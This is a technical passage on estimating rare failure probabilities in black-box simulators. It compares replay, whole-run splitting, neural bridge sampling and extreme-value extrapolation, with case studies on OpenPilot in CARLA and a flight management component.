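Go-Explore is a method for difficult video games. It keeps an archive of cells, which are groups of similar situations, returns to one of them and explores from there. In *Go-Explore* (2019), the game was deterministic, so the program could have returned by replaying the stored actions, but it restored the emulator's state because this was more efficient. *First return, then explore* (2020) also describes returning with a policy trained to reach a chosen cell. Such a policy is unsuitable for splitting because it reaches a similar situation by a different route, and so in a different full state.

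*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) adapted the method to the car and pedestrian crossing. It treated the simulator as a black box and returned to cells by repeating the recorded disturbances. With episodes of 100 steps and no reward for near misses, Go-Explore found collisions, while Monte Carlo tree search and deep reinforcement learning found none in 100 iterations. When the same time was divided into 50 longer steps, tree search also found collisions, and these were more probable than the ones Go-Explore found.

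The experiment shows that replay is practical for a search over 100 steps, but it does not compare replay with restoring a saved state. The runs from such a search cannot be used for a splitting estimate, because each cell contains all runs with similar disturbances at the same step, even if their earlier histories differ, and the program keeps only the best one. The estimate would omit the probability of all the others.

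In *Embodied First Exam*, coding agents often restored saved simulator states when they could. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, succeeded on 28% of 391 tasks with the standard interface. With unlimited resets and the ability to save and restore states, it succeeded on 53%. Of these 206 successes, 66% came in an episode that started from a saved state, 14% in the first episode, and 20% after an ordinary reset. Wang and colleagues report that the model used saved states to retry a hard stage without repeating the whole task. They added resets and saved states together, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from saved states alone.

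Agents that use websites usually cannot save the state of the site. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) describes a program that returns to an earlier page by going back to the start and repeating the actions that led to that page. This restores more than the browser's back button, which can lose the scroll position and text typed into forms, but it adds a lot of time.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) shortens the replay by jumping to the nearest page that can be reloaded from its address and repeating only the actions after it. It replays these actions in a separate browser tab. Before each action, it compares the page with a stored copy and stops if they differ, so a failed replay leaves the original tab unchanged.

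They tested the parts of their program on 155 tasks. The agent completed 54.8% of them without tree search and 51.6% with a simple tree search. The version with page checkpoints and better rules for choosing actions completed 58.7%, and adding replay in a separate tab with comparisons raised this to 60.0%. The last improvement was two tasks, which could easily be chance.

Comparing pages cannot reveal hidden changes on the server. Dihan and colleagues therefore watch for requests that usually change stored data, such as submitting an order. After such a request, the program discards all earlier states and continues its search from the current page. A splitting experiment cannot discard earlier states, because it may still need to copy runs from before the order. As in the earlier refund example, it needs a private copy of the service, which the tester must reset before every replay.

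## Estimates from simulators that can only run whole episodes

Replay needs a simulator that advances step by step. Some simulators instead take all their inputs at the start, run a complete episode and return a result. If the tester can set those inputs, they can apply splitting by copying and changing them. A tester who can only start the simulator and observe the run has to use crude Monte Carlo.

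### Splitting the inputs

Whole-run splitting treats an episode as a function $f(X)$, where $X$ is the vector of inputs and $f$ returns the highest score the episode reached. *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (Walter, 2015) analyses the method in this form, where $f$ is deterministic and all the randomness is in $X$. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) uses the adaptive version.

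1. Draw $N$ input vectors from the nominal model and run a full episode for each.
2. Rank the runs by score. Set the level $L$ so that a fraction $\delta$ of the runs, the safest ones, lie at or below it, and discard those.
3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.
4. Change the inputs of each copy slightly and run a full episode with the new inputs. Accept the change if the score is still above $L$, and otherwise keep the old inputs and score. Do this $T$ times.
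5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the next level would lie at or beyond failure. The estimate is the product of the surviving fractions, times the fraction of the final runs that fail.

A copy starts with the same inputs and the same outcome as its parent, so without step 4 it would add no information.

The change in step 4 has to preserve the nominal model, meaning that inputs drawn from the model still follow it after the change. For independent standard normal inputs, *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) gives a step with this property:

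$$x' = \rho x + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z,$$

where $z$ is a new vector of standard normal numbers and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old vector survives. Each input keeps its variance, since $\rho^2 + (1-\rho^2) = 1$. Under the nominal model, a move from $x$ to $x'$ is also exactly as likely as the reverse move. The acceptance rule therefore needs only the score:

$$\text{accept } x' \text{ if } f(x') > L, \text{ and otherwise keep } x.$$

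Adding noise to $x$ would not preserve the model, because the inputs would drift outwards. The tester could correct for this by sometimes rejecting moves towards less probable inputs, but with many inputs this would reject almost every move. With noise of 0.2 standard deviations per input, this correction alone accepts about 90% of moves with two inputs and 4% with 426. The step with $\rho$ avoids the problem because the normal density cancels out of the acceptance ratio, as *Computationally efficient sampling methods for sparsity promoting hierarchical Bayesian models* (2023) explains.

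Inputs with other distributions can often be computed from normally distributed ones. For example, a uniformly distributed sun angle can be computed from one normally distributed number using a fixed function. Another option is to change each input separately, accept or reject each change using that input's own density, and run one episode with the resulting vector. *Approximate Bayesian Computation by Subset Simulation* (2014) recommends this component-wise step for very high dimensions, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses it to estimate how often language models give harmful or otherwise extreme responses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead uses a step guided by gradients, which requires a score that the tester can differentiate.

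Scores with few distinct values cause ties here too. Walter breaks these ties by giving every run an extra uniform random number that ranks it among runs with the same score. The estimate then has the same statistical properties as with a continuous score. But the extra number is unrelated to how close a run is to failure, so a score that only distinguishes a crash from no crash remains useless for splitting.

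### The cost in full episodes

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, give the number of episodes as

$$N(1+\delta T K), \qquad K \approx \frac{\ln p}{\ln(1-\delta)},$$

where $K$ is the number of rounds. With 1,000 runs, a tenth of them discarded per round and ten steps per copy, a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ takes about 131 rounds and 132,000 episodes. If the copies were independent of their parents, the relative error would be 12%, for which crude Monte Carlo needs about 69 million episodes. At $p = 10^{-3}$, the figures are 67,000 episodes for splitting and 137,000 for crude Monte Carlo, so the advantage is only about twofold.

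Splitting by replay needs at most one full episode for each replacement. Whole-run splitting needs ten in this example, and the copy may still be close to its parent because steps are rejected or because they are small. If each step has a 40% chance of acceptance, only 0.6% of copies are unchanged after ten steps, but with a 5% chance, about 60% are. With $\rho = 0.99$, the new inputs still have a correlation of 0.90 with the old ones after ten accepted steps, compared with 0.35 for $\rho = 0.9$.

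The tester therefore has to choose a middle course. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) advises a step size at which 30% to 50% of changes are accepted, and *Multilevel Sequential Importance Sampling for Rare Event Estimation* (2019) adjusts $\rho$ during the experiment to keep the rate near 44%. The remaining correlation raises the squared error of a level from its ideal value to

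$$\frac{1-p_k}{N p_k}(1+\gamma_k),$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the measure of correlation used in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011). With $\gamma_k = 3$, the tester needs four times as many runs for the same precision.

If the levels are fixed beforehand, this correlation does not bias the estimate, because the step preserves the distribution of runs above the level however slowly the chain moves. But the estimates can vary greatly between repeated experiments. *Sampling Conditionally on a Rare Event via Generalized Splitting* (2019) recommends generalized splitting, a related method in which the number of runs can vary from level to level, for slow-moving chains. It recommends a fixed number of runs for fast-moving chains.

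### Long episodes

A long episode makes it harder to find a good step size, even if the number of inputs stays the same. Suppose that a difference between two runs doubles every second, and that a changed run stays above the level only if it ends within 10 centimetres of its parent. A change at the start can be as large as a tenth of a millimetre in a 10-second episode, but must be smaller than a nanometre in a 30-second one. Larger changes are nearly always rejected, and smaller ones produce almost the same run.

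Gingrich and Geissler (2015) studied this problem in physical systems in *Preserving Correlations Between Trajectories for Efficient Path Sampling*. They found that sampling can remain efficient for very long trajectories if runs that receive similar noise tend to converge, as they did in a model of a magnet. Runs of a car that returns to the middle of its lane after every gust probably converge too, but runs of two cars meeting at a junction may not, since a slight delay can change which car goes first.

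If the inputs are independent and arrive in time order, the tester can also pick a random time and redraw all the inputs after it. This preserves the nominal model as long as the time is chosen independently of the run. Later changes have less time to grow, but every attempt still requires running a full episode.

### Seeds as inputs

If a single seed controls the whole episode, $X$ is one number, and whole-run splitting gains nothing. Generators are designed so that seeds 1,000 and 1,001 give unrelated sequences, so every new seed, however close to the old one, gives an independent draw from the nominal model. If one ordinary episode in 1,000 reaches a level, a new seed reaches it with probability 0.001, and 99% of copies would be unchanged after ten attempts.

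The tester can avoid this by having the simulator read its random numbers from a list that the tester supplies, and can then change each number slightly. The list should assign every number to a source of randomness and a time step. Otherwise, an extra draw early in the episode would shift all the later ones, as happens when all the sources share one generator.

The seed-action simulator described earlier, with one seed per step, lies between these cases. In a 50-step episode, the tester can redraw one seed and keep the other 49. The disturbances at that step change completely, but the other steps use the same random numbers as before.

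### OpenPilot in CARLA

Norden and colleagues used whole-run splitting to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system. In their CARLA simulations, OpenPilot drives one of six cars on a highway for up to ten seconds. The 426 entries of the input vector set the weather, the starting positions and speeds, and 404 weights of the neural network that drives the other five cars. The score is the shortest time to collision during the episode, assuming constant speeds, and an episode fails if the score falls below 0.1 seconds.

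The model draws all these inputs before the first step, so copies of a saved state would never diverge, and splitting mid-episode could not improve on crude Monte Carlo. The only form of splitting that can help here is to change the inputs and rerun the episode from the start.

OpenPilot's components normally exchange messages without waiting for one another, so the order of the messages can vary between runs. Norden and colleagues made the control components run one after another and synchronised the software with the simulator's clock. They do not report how closely repeated runs agreed after these changes. Other researchers found that CARLA runs can vary even in this synchronous mode.

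The splitting experiment was run seven times with 450 initial episodes each, and compared with crude Monte Carlo using the same number of simulations. Splitting was more precise for events rarer than about 1 in 1,000, and crude Monte Carlo was more precise for more common events. For the failure itself, splitting reduced the variance by a factor of up to ten. The crossover near 1 in 1,000 fits the twofold advantage calculated above for $p = 10^{-3}$, since correlation between copies could easily cancel out an advantage of that size.

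The failure rate was roughly 1 in 10,000 episodes, or one failure every 1,250 miles. The reference value comes from about 160,000 ordinary episodes, which would contain only about 16 failures, so its relative error is about 25%.

The paper also claims a reduction of two orders of magnitude compared with standard methods. Splitting alone achieved the tenfold reduction. The larger one came from a second stage, in which the researchers trained a neural network on the failures found by splitting and used it for importance sampling.

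### Neural bridge sampling

Whole-run splitting applies a hard rule: a changed run that falls just short of the level is rejected, however close it came. Neural bridge sampling replaces this with a gradual penalty. If $d(x)$ is the shortfall between a run's score and the failure threshold, round $k$ samples inputs with a density proportional to

$$\rho_0(x)\,e^{-\beta_k d(x)},$$

where $\rho_0$ is the nominal density. The shortfall is zero for failures, and $\beta_k$ grows from round to round, so the runs move steadily towards failure. The method also uses the gradient of the score to choose promising changes, and trains a neural network to map the inputs to a space in which they are easier to explore. The estimate multiplies the ratios between successive rounds, much as splitting multiplies fractions.

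Sinha and colleagues compared it with splitting and crude Monte Carlo on six problems, using 71,000 to 111,000 simulations per estimate. The table gives relative errors derived from the mean-square errors they measured over ten trials. The errors in the calculated column come from applying the formula for crude Monte Carlo to their budgets and failure probabilities.

| Problem | Inputs | Failure probability | Crude Monte Carlo, measured | Crude Monte Carlo, calculated | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
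|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic function | 2 | $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 109% | 158% | 13% | 7% |
| MountainCar | 2 | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 49% | 79% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, stronger thrusters | 100 | $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 105% | 69% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, weaker thrusters | 100 | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 29% | 24% | 12% | 9% |
| Car racing, AttentionAgent | 24 | about $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 104% | 66% | 101% | 48% |
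| Car racing, WorldModel | 24 | about $9.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 98% | 102% | 90% | 35% |

With independent copies, the error of splitting would be 11% or 12% in every row. The actual error was close to this on the synthetic function and the weaker rocket, and slightly further away on the stronger one. The rockets have the most inputs, 100 numbers describing gusts of wind over 20 seconds. In MountainCar, a toy problem in which a car must climb out of a valley, the only inputs are the starting position and speed, yet the error was about seven times what independent copies would give. The failures there occupy a thin, irregular region, so a small change to a failing run usually produces a run that doesn't fail. The number of inputs is therefore a poor predictor of whether whole-run splitting will work.

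Car racing was the hardest case. The inputs set 12 checkpoints that shape the track, and the two driving programs receive only images. The difficulty may arise because moving one checkpoint changes how the car enters every later bend, but the researchers did not test this explanation. Each episode took up to a minute, so the reference values come from only two million runs. The errors in the table do not include any bias.

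Sinha and colleagues conclude that splitting did worse than crude Monte Carlo in MountainCar. But crude Monte Carlo's measured error was 49%, well below the 79% expected from its budget, so its ten trials were probably lucky. The two methods may be about equally good there. For AttentionAgent, crude Monte Carlo was unlucky instead, and splitting was probably the worse method.

Neural bridge sampling had the smallest error in all six problems. It needs the gradient of the score, which many simulators cannot supply. In car racing, the researchers estimated the gradient with a statistical model fitted to earlier runs.

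### A flight planner without intermediate steps

Some systems compute their whole output at once. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested a component that calculates an aircraft's path from a complete flight plan. The component fails if the stated length of a turn differs by more than ten feet from the length implied by the turn's angle and radius. Running it on partial plans was possible but would have taken too much computation, so their search picks a seed for each of 12 waypoints and runs the component only when the plan is complete.

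In 5,000 runs each, the search found 4,394 failures, ordinary random plans produced five, and plans sampled from a database of real routes produced none. As with other adaptive stress tests, the search's 88% hit rate does not estimate the failure rate. The random plans give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03% to 0.23%.

Whole-run splitting could be applied to the same component. Each waypoint depends on four normally distributed numbers, for its direction, its distance and the wind, so a plan has 48 inputs that the tester could change with the step described above. The score is the difficulty, because the two lengths differed by about two inches in a typical random plan but by about three nautical miles in one of the failures. Moss and colleagues describe their measure as a noisy indication of how close a plan is to failure. Many failures came from two waypoints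 in almost the same place, so the distance between neighbouring waypoints might make a better level function, if every failure still receives the highest score.

### Noise that the tester cannot set

So far, we have assumed that the same inputs always give the same score. If the simulator adds its own noise, a run can pass a level by chance, and the tester has to be careful about how to handle that run afterwards.

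In the extreme case, the inputs make no difference. The level is a near miss, which the noise causes in 10% of runs. A tenth of the near misses are failures, so the true failure probability is 0.01.

| What the tester does with runs that passed the level | Calculation | Estimate on average |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps each run with its original score | $0.1 \times 0.1$ | 0.01 |
| Reruns the inputs and counts the new scores | $0.1 \times 0.01$ | 0.001 |
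| Reruns the inputs ten times and keeps the worst score so far | $0.1 \times 0.186$ | 0.0186 |

In the second row, the tester selected runs for their unusual noise and then replaced that noise with ordinary noise, much like the tester who redrew the instrument fault after a restore. The bias grows with each level at which this happens. In the third row, the kept inputs get ten extra chances to fail.

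The remedy is to treat the noise as part of the state. If the tester can control the noise, they can add its random numbers to the input vector and change them by the same small steps. If not, they can store each set of inputs with the score from its accepted run. Each proposed change then uses slightly different inputs and completely new noise, and is accepted or rejected based on a single run. This preserves the nominal model, so the estimate covers failures caused by either the inputs or the noise. As with snapshots, the noise must be independent between runs and have the same distribution throughout the experiment.

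The drawback is a lower acceptance rate. In the example, a new run passes the level no more often than an ordinary episode does, so splitting is no better than it was with raw seeds. In general, the acceptance rate can't exceed the rate at which the most dangerous inputs pass the level. If those inputs pass in only 2% of runs, at least 98% of attempts are rejected.

Averaging the score over several runs reduces the noise, but it also changes the event whose probability is being estimated. Inputs that lead to a crash in 1% of runs may have a safe average score. Norden and colleagues instead suggest letting $f$ be a random function when the driving policy is not deterministic, which is consistent with treating the noise as part of the state.

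### When no failure occurs

A tester who cannot set any inputs can only run independent episodes and count failures. If none of $n$ episodes fails, the estimated failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. As with undetected divergence, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about $3/n$. It rises to about $4.7/n$ after one failure and $10.5/n$ after five.

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes three million episodes without a failure, or 35 days at one episode a second. If each episode takes a minute, as in the slowest car-racing simulations, the same test takes 5.7 years on one processor or about three weeks on 96.

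The limit applies only to the distribution the episodes came from. The flight planner had no failures on 5,000 database routes, which puts its failure rate on such routes below 0.06%, while its estimated failure rate on the random plans was 0.1%. Both can be true because the random plans could place waypoints where real routes would not.

Repeated attempts also weaken the limit. Suppose the true rate is $3/n$ and a tester responds to each failed test with a fix that has no effect, then runs another $n$ episodes. The chance that at least one of ten such tests is free of failures is 40%. A tester who reports only the successful test would claim far more confidence than the evidence supports.

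### Extrapolating from near misses

If the simulator returns a score, the runs that came closest to failure contain some information about the failures that did not occur. The tester can fit a curve to the highest scores and extend it to the failure threshold. The standard curve from extreme-value statistics, the generalized Pareto distribution, gives the probability of exceeding a high score $u$ by more than $y$ as

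$$P\big(f(X) > u+y\big) = p_u\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $p_u$ is the fraction of runs above $u$, $\sigma$ is a scale and $\xi$ describes the shape of the tail. For $\xi = 0$, it becomes the exponential curve $p_u e^{-y/\sigma}$.

The result depends heavily on the shape. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs exceed $u$ and that failure begins at $y = 9.2\sigma$.

| Shape $\xi$ | Estimated failure probability |
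|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 0 | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| −0.1 | $1.1 \times 10^{-13}$ |

With 100 runs above $u$, the standard error of $\xi$ is itself about 0.1, so the data could not distinguish between these three answers.

Extrapolation also assumes that failures are more extreme versions of the near misses. In the OpenPilot experiment, the probability of short times to collision began to fall steeply near one second, and a curve fitted only to longer times might have missed this change. For the flight planner, errors of two inches would not suggest that an error of three nautical miles is possible. Similarly, an aircraft's recorded near misses would not suggest failures caused by a rare instrument fault if none of them involved that fault. The upper limit of $3/n$ does not depend on the shape of the tail, but 10,000 episodes without a failure only lower it to 0.03%.
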